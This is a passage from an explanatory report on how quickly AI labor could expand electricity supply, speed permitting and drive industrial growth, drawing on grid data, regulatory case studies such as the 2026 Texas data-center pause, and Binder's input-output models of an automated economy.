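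Commissioning, the testing before normal operation, is a smaller part of the wait. GE Vernova announced a German wind project in November 2026. Delivery of the project's three turbines should begin in August 2027, and commissioning should follow in December. A large gas plant has more systems to test, but testing would still take much less time than waiting for the turbines.

Solar farms avoid the turbine queue. Builders can often finish one in about a year once they have the site, the equipment and a grid connection. In Texas, peak solar output rose from 4 gigawatts in December 2020 to almost 30 in September 2025, and batteries went from almost nothing to 8.6 gigawatts. But solar panels produce much less on average than at their peak. If they average 20 percent of their capacity, a one-gigawatt data center would need five gigawatts of panels, plus batteries for the night and another source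 for long cloudy spells.

Grid planners allow for this by counting only the power they can rely on when supply is tight. The United States is adding more than 20 gigawatts of solar and more than 20 gigawatts of batteries a year, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that all new sources together add only about 15 gigawatts of reliable capacity. Four-hour batteries, for example, help a grid through a four-hour shortage, but once the grid has enough of them, the remaining risk comes from longer shortages.

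Nuclear plants run day and night but take the longest to build. The two newest large American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, began construction in 2013 and entered service in 2023 and 2024. Chinese reactors usually take about five to seven years. Restarting a closed reactor avoids most of the construction, and eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* describes a plan to bring back 835 megawatts at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

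### What AI labor could shorten

The table separates the work AI labor could do at each step from the work that needs more factories, equipment or manual workers.

| Step | Recent US wait | What AI labor could do | What would still take physical capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | Varies widely | Compare sites, prepare applications | Surveys of the land and wildlife |
| Gas turbines | 3–5 years | Run factories better, trace defects | Casting, machining and testing parts |
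| Large transformers | 2.5–4 years | Adapt designs, schedule production | Making electrical steel, winding coils |
| Grid connection | 55 months (2023 median) | Run and repeat grid studies | Building lines and substations |
| Construction | Up to 2 years | Schedule crews and deliveries | Manual work and heavy equipment |
| Commissioning | Months | Diagnose faults, write test reports | Running the plant under load |

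Because the steps overlap, greatly shortening one of them may not make a plant open any sooner. Suppose a gas plant's turbines arrive after 48 months and take another 12 to install and test. The transformer arrives after 33 months, and the grid connection is ready after 55, including 34 months of grid studies. The plant opens after 60 months. If AI labor cut the studies to 3 months, the connection would be ready after 24 months, but the plant would still open after 60 because of the turbines.

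A solar farm would gain much more because it doesn't have to wait for turbines. It could open after about 36 months instead of 55, including three months to install the transformer. The transformer would then be the bottleneck, so speeding up grid studies further wouldn't help until factories made transformers faster.

AI labor might therefore save the most time inside the factories that make the equipment. If it raised GE Vernova's output by half without new machines, the company would reach its 2030 target immediately and could fill its current orders in four years instead of six. Forethought estimates that the best firms are three times as productive as average ones, so a gain of that size seems possible. But GE Vernova is probably already much better run than the average manufacturer, and its suppliers would have to expand too.

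Published measurements of AI shortening any of these steps are scarce. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* summarizes an IEA report that found the energy sector slow to adopt AI. One obstacle is access to data, since open-data policies for electricity cover only 10 percent of the world's electricity consumption. The clearest recent improvement in American grid studies came from a rule change in June 2026, when federal regulators approved a fast track of about ten months for some new power plants on PJM, the largest US grid. Cheap AI labor could even lengthen the queue if developers used it to file many more speculative requests.

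AI data centers can also use the existing grid more flexibly. Grid operators build for peaks that last only a few hours a year, and in 2024, 42 percent of the capacity on the main Texas grid was idle half the time. A data center that agreed to use less power during those peaks could connect before the utility finished upgrading the grid. Meta already targets only 99 percent availability for many of its AI data centers, which allows about 88 hours a year without power.

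According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, such flexibility could make room for tens of gigawatts, though they expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow its adoption. *Power Access for AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that grid studies usually assume a site's data center, batteries and generators will all strain the grid at once, even if the batteries and generators are there to offset the data center's demand. AI labor could plan when to pause training or send users' requests to another region, but grid operators would have to change these studies before flexible sites could connect sooner.

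### Whether buyers can work around the grid

Some observers think power could put a hard limit on AI. In 2025 the economist Paul Krugman warned in *What Happens If AI Hits An Energy Wall?* that companies might stop investing once they realized they could not power their data centers, which could cause a recession. CSIS reports in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* that the wait for power is up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, and that the biggest cloud companies cannot get enough electricity for the chips they already have.

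Others expect companies to get around the problem by paying more. A December 2025 essay in Epoch AI's research collection *AI energy use* argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Levitt and Giuffre, of S&P Global, write that the grid's limits will make it more expensive to get power quickly but won't leave data centers without it.

The best-known example is the data center in Memphis that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in 2024. At first it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on site. But Krugman cites reporting that 35 turbines ran without the pollution controls that federal rules typically require, in an area with high rates of emergency visits for asthma. They also ran without permits until the county approved 15 of them.

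Many other companies now plan to generate their own power. Rabobank counts more than 130 gigawatts of proposed generation at American data centers, over 80 percent of it from gas. Developers can install fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, in as little as 90 days, while the largest turbines take three to seven years. SemiAnalysis found 12 suppliers that had each won more than 400 megawatts of orders for on-site gas generation at US data centers. This range of equipment and suppliers helps explain why the shortage at the main turbine makers has not stopped the building boom.

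Rabobank estimates that on-site power costs $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90 to $95 for grid alternatives. Running a one-gigawatt data center on it all year would therefore cost $44 million to $660 million more. Power makes up only 10 to 15 percent of a data center's total cost, so this would raise the total by 0.5 to 12.5 percent. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt can bring in tens of billions of dollars a year for a company like Anthropic, so opening even a few months earlier could easily cover the extra cost of electricity.

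The evidence so far suggests that AI companies can work around the grid. Epoch estimates that AI data centers had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, as much as New York State uses at its peak, and their power needs have been roughly doubling every year. Securing power still delays individual projects and determines where companies build. SemiAnalysis found that slow permitting for on-site gas power had already delayed one of the gigawatt-scale Stargate sites.

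The workaround is less useful for the rest of industry. If electricity made up 40 percent of the cost of a metal, the largest price increase in Rabobank's range would raise the metal's cost by a third, and few producers could afford that. AI companies can also outbid other buyers for scarce equipment. Siemens Energy's customers, for instance, pay a premium for faster delivery, which gets one buyer a turbine sooner but does not increase the number of turbines. In an AI boom, AI companies could therefore have plenty of power while the factories needed to double physical output waited longer for theirs.

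### How China builds power

China has much less trouble supplying electricity than the United States. According to a 2025 policy document from Anthropic, China added more than 400 gigawatts of capacity to its grid in 2024, while the United States added several dozen. After visiting Chinese AI centers in 2025, the technology analyst Rui Ma reported that people there treated energy as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025).

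Comparing total capacity added exaggerates China's lead in reliable power, because wind and solar made up 83 percent of China's additions, according to the Delaware Valley Journal. But China added 54 gigawatts of coal and gas alone, more than three times the 15 gigawatts of reliable capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add each year. The American figure subtracts plants that close, so the real ratio is somewhat lower.

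A country can add power quickly even if each plant takes years to build, as long as it starts enough plants every year. If a coal plant took three years to build and China wanted to open 54 gigawatts annually, it would need 162 gigawatts under construction at any time. It would also need enough equipment factories and trained crews for that work. The United States could copy China's designs and schedules quite quickly with AI labor, but building the factories and training the crews would take longer. Even in China, a new data center still needs a connection to a grid with spare capacity.

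### Energy payback time

Energy payback time is how long a generator takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. If this time were very long, an economy could not expand its energy supply quickly, because building generators would use too much of its existing energy.

Take one kilowatt of solar panels in a sunny place, with an average output of 20 percent of their maximum. In a year they produce

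1 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.2 = 1,752 kilowatt-hours

Suppose that making and installing a set of solar panels takes 1,750 kilowatt-hours and that the panels generate that much in a year, which is roughly realistic for a large modern solar farm. Over a life of 25 years, they produce 25 times the energy used to make and install them.

If people used all the electricity from the panels to make more panels, and each new panel started working immediately, the supply would double in about eight months. In practice there is a gap between spending the energy and getting any back. Let P be the payback time in years, T the length of that gap and g the yearly growth rate. Panels that start working today used energy from T years ago, when there were fewer panels to supply it, so

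g × P = e^(−gT)

With P equal to one year, a one-year gap gives a doubling time of about 15 months, and a four-year gap gives 2.3 years. Using only part of the electricity to build panels would slow this growth, but it could slow a lot and still outpace world electricity demand, which grew by 3 percent in 2025 and would take 23 years to double at that rate.

The energy needed to build a single project is also small. Making the five gigawatts of panels for a one-gigawatt data center would take about 8.8 terawatt-hours, or less than 0.03 percent of the world's yearly electricity, and the batteries would take some more. The developer could easily get that much energy but could still wait years for a transformer and a grid connection. For panel production to double every eight months, the factories that make panels, glass and wiring, and the mines that supply them, would have to double their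 output that quickly too.

About 57 gigawatts of proposed plants have passed PJM's studies and have received or signed connection agreements. But since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 gigawatts of PJM projects after signing, largely because officials denied permits, equipment came late or financing fell through. Between January 2023 and January 2026, permitting accounted for 29 percent of changes to project schedules and other milestones, and supply-chain delays accounted for 23 percent.

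## Speeding up regulation and permits

Before anyone can build a power plant, mine or factory, the developer usually needs several approvals. A difficult approval can involve all of the following:

- preparing documents that describe the project and its likely effects;
- physical testing, such as wildlife surveys or trials of a new reactor fuel;
- agency review, in which officials check the documents and ask for more information;
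- public consultation, in which residents and other groups comment;
- fixed waiting periods that the law requires between steps;
- a political decision by a council, minister or governor;
- litigation, if opponents challenge the decision in court.

### One permit with instant paperwork

In the United States, a federal agency often has to write an environmental impact statement before it approves a major project. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) estimates that a statement usually takes two to four years and costs between $100,000 and $1 million.

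Suppose a company wants to build a power line across federal land, and approval takes 54 months, including a lawsuit. Now suppose AI makes all the reading and writing instant for the company, the agency and the lawyers. The months in the table are invented, but they give a rough idea of how much of the wait would remain.

| Part of the approval | Months today | Months with instant paperwork |
|---|---|---|
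| Surveys of land and wildlife | 12 | 12 |
| Preparing documents | 6 | 0 |
| Agency review | 12 | 2 |
| Public consultation | 6 | 3 |
| Fixed waiting periods | 2 | 2 |
| Political decision | 4 | 4 |
| Litigation | 12 | 10 |
| Total | 54 | 33 |

The total falls by 21 months, or 39 percent. Ecologists still need a year for the surveys because they have to observe the land in every season, and the court still takes ten months because judges have other cases to hear. Without a lawsuit, the approval time would fall by 45 percent, from 42 months to 23.

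Changing the order of the steps could also save a lot of time. In October 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, finalized a rule on hearings in which opponents contest a license. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026), these hearings often took years, but must now finish within 6, 12 or 18 months, depending on their complexity, and can start during the technical review. If a similar hearing replaced the lawsuit over the power line and ran alongside the other steps, the contested project would take no longer than an uncontested one.

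### What AI has saved so far

The best measurements cover single tasks. PNNL's presentation *PermitAI* reports results from tests of its AI tools for environmental reviews with government staff. Across more than ten real cases, one tool cut the time needed to sort and summarize public comments by an average of 94 percent. Another made researching earlier reviews about 50 percent more efficient. Drafting sections of an impact statement took at most about 15 percent less time. An analyst who divided her time equally among the three tasks would save about half of it.

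The 15 percent figure for drafting comes from a test that PNNL ran with OpenAI, described in PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026). Nineteen experts created 102 drafting tasks from published impact statements. The researchers gave the tasks to AI coding agents and found the drafts promising but still in need of human oversight. The figure is an estimate of what such agents could save, and nobody has yet measured the savings in a real review.

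English councils have tried similar tools. In a trial at Greater Cambridge, one called PlanAI cut the time to analyze responses to a planning consultation from 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a blog post from the UK housing ministry. Five other planning authorities then tested it and cut their time by around 90 percent. But some spent two to three weeks removing personal details, formatting the data and rerunning the tool until the results were usable. Since 18.5 hours is about two and a half working days, a council with a similar workload could finish later with the tool than without it, at least the first time.

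Another British tool, Extract, turns old planning maps and orders into digital records. The UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which helped build it, tested it on 413 documents for its *Extract evaluation*. Extract produced a draft in about two minutes, and around two thirds of drafts should need only minor edits. The evaluation estimates that Extract saves 40 to 55 percent of staff time, after counting the time people spend on corrections. It concludes that the tool was not suitable for use without human review.

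The Department of Energy (2026) reports that an AI tool from the company Everstar produced a 208-page nuclear licensing document in one day, a task that usually takes a team four to six weeks. This was a demonstration, and the document covered only one chapter of a license application. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that an expert found it about as good as a "Revision 0 document", or first draft. TerraPower, which is building a reactor in Wyoming, also uses AI for its permit documents. In Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026), Jackson Harter, a scientist who has worked on models for the NRC's review of that reactor, says that AI can get him "between 70 and 90% of the way there", and that an expert then has to examine the result.

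Drug regulators also use AI. The US Food and Drug Administration introduced an assistant called Elsa in June 2025, after a pilot in which one reviewer reported doing some tasks in minutes that had taken three days. The agency aims to decide on a standard new drug within ten months of accepting the application, so even instant review would bring most drugs to patients less than a year sooner. The clinical trials before review usually take several years.

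There is much less evidence that AI has shortened whole approvals. An NRC official said in June 2026 that AI was already cutting months from licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). But the NRC was changing its procedures during the same period, so the effect of AI is hard to isolate. *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025) attributes reductions of up to eight months in construction-permit schedules to parallel reviews, better management and changes in how the NRC works with its safety advisers.

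The UK government wants to cut the time for decisions on home extensions and similar projects in England from eight weeks to four. Three councils began testing an AI prototype for this in May 2026, according to the government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times*. The government has not yet published results.

### Why faster applications may not bring faster approvals

A developer and a regulator that both use AI can still lose months waiting for each other's replies. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, 2026) studied 1,236 documents from NRC reviews of advanced reactors. These reviews routinely take more than three years, and Dave estimates that they would take 21 months if the applicant and the NRC used AI agents separately. The remaining delay comes from the formal exchange of questions and answers between them.

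Dave proposes a shared protocol that would let the two sides' agents settle routine questions directly, while people kept control of decisions that affect safety. His slides, *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (2026), report that 95 percent of past exchanges raised no issue that blocked approval, and estimate that reviews would take 15 months with the protocol. Only the version with the protocol would meet the 18-month limit President Trump ordered in 2025.

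The slides compare the 15 months with the seven years that the reactor company NuScale needed, but they also give the reduction as 65 percent. That implies a starting point of about 43 months, which is the fairer comparison. Dave has built a working pilot, but both estimates come from his own model, and no reactor has gone through a full review this way.

Regulators may also receive more applications as AI makes them cheaper to write. Suppose an agency receives 100 applications a year and decides all of them, with no backlog. AI then lets it decide 200 a year, but developers now file 300. The backlog grows by 100 a year, and after two years a new application has to wait a year before anyone looks at it.

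The NRC could face this problem soon. In July 2025, it was already preparing for a rush of applications with fewer staff, according to Nuclear News' *NRC confronts “unprecedented position”* (2025). The White House has since proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most experienced people and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows". AI can help a new employee find earlier decisions, but someone still has to recognize an unsafe design and take responsibility for rejecting it.

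Opponents will have AI too. A British service called Objector already uses it to find grounds for opposing a planning application and write the objection, for about £45. PNNL's tool can sort more than 2,500 comments an hour, so many near-identical letters need not cause much delay. A hundred different objections that each have some legal merit would be a bigger problem, because officials have to answer them well enough to satisfy a court. AI could draft the answers, but if an objection identifies a real flaw, the project might need another survey or a new route for the power line.

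Some of the delay is deliberate. A comment period gives residents time to learn about a project, read the documents, talk to their neighbors and find a lawyer. AI could make that easier. Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI is entering federal permitting*, an advocacy group's response to PNNL's tools, suggests the tools could help the public find past decisions and chances to comment. A legislature might then reasonably shorten the comment period. But it would have to choose to do so, and the people who rely on the delay to fight projects would resist.

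### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told regulators to stop connecting new data centers to the state's main grid until they had audited the projects waiting to join. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and that about 90 percent of the requests came from data centers. Abbott wanted to protect the grid, electricity bills and water supplies. Developers had to disclose their owners, finances, power and water use, and plans for limiting noise and traffic.

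The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving the start-up of data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. It also postponed its first group study of large power users, which would have decided how much power each project could get. Some projects could probably avoid the pause. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that it might not apply to sites that generated all their own power or were in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region.

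Many of the requests were speculative. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that when ERCOT sorted them in September, it excluded 373 projects totaling 302 gigawatts from the group study and put only 204 projects, totaling 66 gigawatts, in its top tier. AI labor could have done this sorting much sooner, which would have helped ERCOT plan for the projects likely to go ahead.

On September 21 Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. Campaigners noticed that some construction permits for data centers still got through. The state's environmental agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and required applications on paper, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Officials gave up faster permit processing to enforce a political decision.

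FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that the agency was issuing environmental permits again by November 16 and that SpaceX received one for a $24 billion data center. But there was no public sign by November 28 that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT has to file its reports by December 10, and the state's utility commission plans to discuss them on December 17.

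By November 5, three months after Abbott's order, ERCOT had responses from 93 percent of the 465 projects in its audit. AI agents might have gathered and checked that information in a few weeks, which would have brought the decision forward but wouldn't have settled what to decide. Abbott lost the election on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January and has promised to keep data center approvals paused until lawmakers pass stricter rules.

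The length of the pause now depends heavily on the legislature, which holds a regular session once every two years. If it passes a law in the spring of 2027, the pause could last less than a year. If lawmakers can't agree, they would have to wait until their next regular session in 2029, unless the governor calls a special one. The effect on construction is uncertain too. *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reports that policy watchers doubted in August that the audit would do much to curb the growth of data centers.

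### Whether competition defeats restraint

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, accepts that regulation will slow automation but thinks stopping it entirely would be very hard. If one American state bans robots, the factories will go to another state, which will collect the profits. Binder, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that the same pressure applies between countries. Even if the United States and China both banned robots, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology, and Binder thinks at least one country would allow it.

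Competition between states did not prevent the pause in Texas. New York had begun a year-long halt on similar projects in July, as IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* reports. Texas introduced its own restrictions within weeks, though it could have used New York's halt to attract more projects. Voters worried about their water and electricity bills may care little that another state will get the investment. A developer that moves also has to find a new site and join another grid queue, so competition between states takes years to have its full effect. Still, a pause of a few months is a weak test of Binder's argument, which is about whether restrictions can last.

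Some restrictions have lasted for decades. Austrian voters narrowly rejected nuclear power in a 1978 referendum, after the country had finished building a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf. The plant never opened, and Austria still has no nuclear power, though several of its neighbors built reactors. Farmers in the European Union commercially grow only one genetically modified crop, a type of maize that regulators approved in 1998. Since then, farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina have planted genetically modified crops on a huge scale.

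Both examples show that a country can keep refusing a technology while its competitors use it, but that its refusal doesn't stop them. Binder's argument requires only that a few governments allow automated industry, so that it can grow somewhere. The Austrian experience is more relevant to people who want to know how long the transition will take in their own country.

Austria and the European Union also gave up fairly little. Austria could use hydropower and buy electricity from its neighbors, and European farmers could import genetically modified soy to feed their animals. A country that refused automated industry might give up far more. Suppose two countries start with equal physical output. One allows full automation and doubles its output every two years, while the other refuses and grows 2 percent a year. After ten years, the first produces 26 times as much as the second. No country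 has ever kept up a restriction that made it give up so much, so the history of nuclear power and genetically modified crops is weak evidence that one would.

The disadvantage of refusing permits would become obvious only after automated industry had begun to grow quickly somewhere. In the first year or two, a government would see a large investment boom abroad and many angry residents at home, and it might well side with the residents. Imports could also make it easier to refuse, because a country that bought cheap machines from automated factories abroad would get many of the benefits without having the factories. It could not rely on a rival for weapons in the same way, so military competition would probably put more pressure on it than trade would.

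Binder also assumes that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. But only a few companies can currently make the most advanced AI chips, and the governments that control those companies could withhold the chips from a country that wanted to go ahead alone. An agreement among those governments would be much easier to enforce than one covering every country. It would still be fragile, because each government would gain a great deal by breaking it and other countries would have a strong reason to build their own chip factories.

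### Whether AI labor can change what people permit

Developers can make projects more acceptable by offering better terms. AI engineers could design quieter cooling systems, find sites farther from homes, or plan a data center that brings its own power and reuses its water. The Texas audit covered all of these issues. Developers could also share the profits. If a one-gigawatt data center brought in $10 billion a year and its owner gave 1 percent to the 20,000 nearest households, each would receive $5,000 a year. Many people would accept a data center nearby for that, but some would regard the money as a bribe, and it would not persuade someone who objects to AI itself.

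AI labor could also provide better evidence that a project is safe. Researchers at the University of Wyoming and the Idaho National Laboratory are using AI to coordinate simulations of how heat moves through nuclear fuel, partly to reduce the number of expensive physical experiments. Better predictions may convince regulators, who can check the methods, but most residents cannot check them and may trust a reactor design more after it has run for ten years without an accident. AI labor can help prevent accidents during that time, but the reactor would still have to run for ten years.

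Using AI in the approval process might reduce trust, although the limited evidence is encouraging. In its most recent local plan consultation, Greater Cambridge let people opt out of having AI summarize their comments, and only about 5 percent did. But planning officers still made the decisions, and people might react very differently if an AI system approved a power plant next to their homes.

Companies could also use AI to campaign for their projects by answering residents' questions and tailoring arguments to each resident. Opponents could do the same, and in a dispute over data centers they could point out that the companies were using AI to win permission for more AI. Money would give the companies an advantage in advertising and research, but residents can vote, and in Texas the candidate who promised the longer pause won.

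## How fast an automated economy could rebuild itself

Shortages of robots, equipment and electricity depend on each other. A power plant needs turbines, a turbine factory needs steel and machine tools, and a steel mill needs electricity. Even if robots could do every job and governments approved every project, industry could grow only as fast as these sectors supplied one another. Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates this speed from US government statistics in an article summarizing a longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, but that the first doubling would take roughly four to five years because today's economy makes too few machines and metals.

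### Input-output tables and the maximum growth rate

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminum. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. The Census Bureau now surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns their answers into tables. The latest detailed tables describe about 400 industries as they were in 2017. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry owns.

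The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. In a simple example, an economy has no human workers and produces only machines and electricity. A machine in a factory uses one unit of electricity to make one new machine a year, and a machine in a power plant generates one unit a year. Each factory machine therefore needs one power-plant machine to supply it, and together they make one new machine a year. If machines are split evenly between factories and power plants, the economy grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and doubles every 1.4 years (0.69 divided by the rate, because growth compounds continuously). Any other split would be slower, because either some electricity would go to waste or some factory machines would stand idle. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, the rate would fall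 to 0.4.

For a real economy, let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. The maximum growth rate is the value of g that solves

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

with every industry producing something. Here Ax is what industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital they need in order to grow at rate g. The solution also gives the mix of industries that can sustain that growth.

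### A doubling every year with 2017 methods

Binder solved this equation for the United States, assuming that robots and computers replace workers and that production methods otherwise stay the same. In his central case, a robot costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers, because it also works nights and weekends. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data center, and replaces 130 workers.

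| How industry uses its plants | Maximum growth rate per year | Doubling time | Doubling time if robots cost ten times as much and AI needs ten times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| At full capacity during existing shifts | 0.72 | 1.0 years | 1.7 years |
| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of the week | 1.26 | 0.6 years | 1.0 years |

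An automated economy grows so much faster than today's mainly because it can reinvest far more. Binder notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Building factories much faster today would have little point, since nobody would be available to work in them.

The cost of robots has a fairly small effect on growth because robots and data centers make up only about 2 percent of output in the fast-growing economy. If they were free, the growth rate would rise only from 0.56 to 0.61. The humanoids at Leju's bearing factory are so slow that, even running day and night, each would replace about 1.2 people rather than four. That would make their labor about three times as expensive as Binder assumes, which is still within the range he tests. But testing the price of robot labor doesn't answer the harder question of whether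 robots can do all the jobs.

Results for other rich countries are similar. In a discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder wrote that he couldn't find reliable Chinese data but expected a somewhat higher rate there, because Chinese industry uses more labor. Robots would make that labor cheap, and each unit of output would need less capital besides the robots.

Scarce metals barely slow growth in the model. As rich deposits run out, mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc might take two to three times as much capital, and mining iron about one and a half times as much, but together these increases lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil is a bigger problem, since building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's reserves. With plants running around the clock, switching to nuclear power would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.50, and switching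 to solar panels with four-hour batteries would cut it to 0.45. A reader objected that reliable power needs far more than four hours of storage, and Binder agreed, so the true figure for solar is probably lower unless batteries become much cheaper.

Construction lags slow growth less than one might expect. The steel and machines in a factory produce nothing until it is finished, so a lag reduces growth more in an economy that could otherwise grow faster. If buildings become useful an average of two years after builders commit the materials, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.49 per year, but the economy still doubles every 1.4 years. A country can keep growing quickly despite slow projects if it starts enough of them every year, as China does with power plants.

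### Why growth cannot start at the maximum rate

The maximum growth rate requires the right mix of industries, which no country has today. The table compares industries' shares of current US output with their shares in Binder's fastest-growing economy.

| Industry | Share today | Share at maximum growth | Increase in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% | 16-fold |
| Primary metals, such as steel | 0.6% | 6.7% | 11-fold |
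| Fabricated metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% | 6-fold |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% | 6-fold |
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% | 4-fold |

The economy of machines and electricity grows more slowly at first if too few of its machines are in factories. Suppose it has 100 machines, with 20 in factories and 80 in power plants, and households use 60 of the 80 units of electricity. It makes only 20 new machines a year, so its stock of machines initially grows at a rate of 0.2 instead of 0.5. If households keep using 60 units, each extra factory machine needs an extra power-plant machine, as before. Machine production then doubles every 1.4 years. Electricity takes 3.2 years to double the first time because most of it initially goes to households, whose use doesn't grow. The second doubling takes 1.9 years, and the third takes 1.6.

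Binder also gives a simple formula for the first doubling. Suppose the existing economy produces a constant output Y each year, and investors put a share s of it into automated industry. Let K be the capital of that industry, which starts at zero. It reinvests all its own output and so grows at the maximum rate g, on top of what investors add:

dK/dt = gK + sY

Solving this gives

K = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

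Total output has doubled once automated industry can produce as much as the existing economy. That takes capital of κY, where κ (kappa) is the capital needed per unit of yearly output. Setting K equal to κY gives the time to the first doubling:

t = (1/g) ln(1 + κg/s)

In the United States κ is about 3, and about 13 percent of GDP (s) goes into buildings, equipment and housing. With g = 0.56, κg/s is 12.9, so t = ln(13.9)/0.56, or 4.7 years. The table shows how t changes with the share invested and the growth rate.

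| Share of output invested | g = 0.28 | g = 0.56 | g = 1.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.9 years | 9.2 years | 5.2 years |
| 5% | 10.3 years | 6.3 years | 3.8 years |
| 13% | 7.2 years | 4.7 years | 2.9 years |

Cutting investment from 13 percent to 1 percent only about doubles the wait, because after the first few years most of the new capital comes from automated industry. A few determined investors could therefore start the transition without the support of most of the economy. They would still need a high growth rate, which depends on technology and construction speed.

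The 13 percent is the most that investors could plausibly redirect. It includes all spending on new homes and on replacing worn-out equipment, so redirecting all of it would cause the existing economy to start running down. On the other hand, the κ of 3 describes today's mix of output, which needs a lot of housing and office space. An industry that grows at 0.56 a year by reinvesting everything needs only about 1.8 units of capital for each unit of machines and materials it makes. If those machines and materials count toward the total, output doubles after 3.9 years.

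### How the shortage moves from one sector to the next

Binder's more detailed model divides the US economy into 71 sectors and tracks the capital in each. An imaginary planner decides how much each sector produces and where to invest. The planner must keep consumption at today's level, and foreign trade stays as it is. The planner's final goal makes little difference if the period is long enough. Even a planner who wanted as many shoes as possible would spend the first years building machinery and power plants, and switch to shoes only near the end.

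Binder measures the economy's size mainly by the output of utilities, which supply electricity and other energy. These are the times until that output reaches two, four and eight times its current level, alongside the formula's results for total output.

| Method | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula with g = 0.56 | 4.7 years | 6.6 years | 8.1 years |
| Sector model, plants used as today | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
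| Sector model, plants running around the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

The formula gives results close to the sector model's, even though it leaves out almost all the detail. In both, the second doubling takes less than half as long as the first if plants run as they do today.

The supply of human workers limits production until automation removes that limit. Machinery and metals then become the scarcest goods, but these sectors are small enough to double within months by taking steel, electricity and construction crews from the rest of the economy. Construction takes somewhat longer to expand. Energy takes the longest, because the sector is already large and each new power plant needs a lot of capital. This order fits the evidence on American power plants, where developers can find the money and the land but wait years for turbines and transformers.

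Completely relieving one of these shortages raises growth only until something else limits it. In the economy of machines and electricity, free electricity would raise the maximum growth rate from 0.5 to 1, and the economy would then grow only as fast as factory machines could make more machines. In a later version of Binder's model that uses capital more efficiently, free energy raised the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, at which point machine tools and steel became the main limit. AI labor would therefore have to work on several bottlenecks at once, or move quickly to the next as each one eased.

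Robots are not the tightest limit. The model has about 20 million of them after roughly four years, broadly in line with the production rates Denain and Rivière consider plausible. Salvaging materials from existing buildings and equipment would not help much. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but people are using most of them, and a house contains little that a factory needs. Even if builders recovered an unrealistically high share of the materials, energy output would double only a few months sooner.

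Part of the gain from running around the clock probably comes from existing power plants. American utilities run at 73 percent of capacity, according to Binder's data. If they could use all of it, they would produce 37 percent more without new plants. Gas plants could supply some of that increase, but solar farms can't run at night.

Construction lags affect the first doubling much more than the growth rate that follows. The economy starts with few machine factories, and each month of construction on a new one delays everything it would help to build. The next table shows how long energy output takes to double and to quadruple when plants run around the clock. The savings rate is the maximum share of output that goes into investment.

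| Savings rate | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, first doubling | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 50%, fourfold output | 4.5 years | 6.6 years | 8.4 years |
| 30%, first doubling | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |
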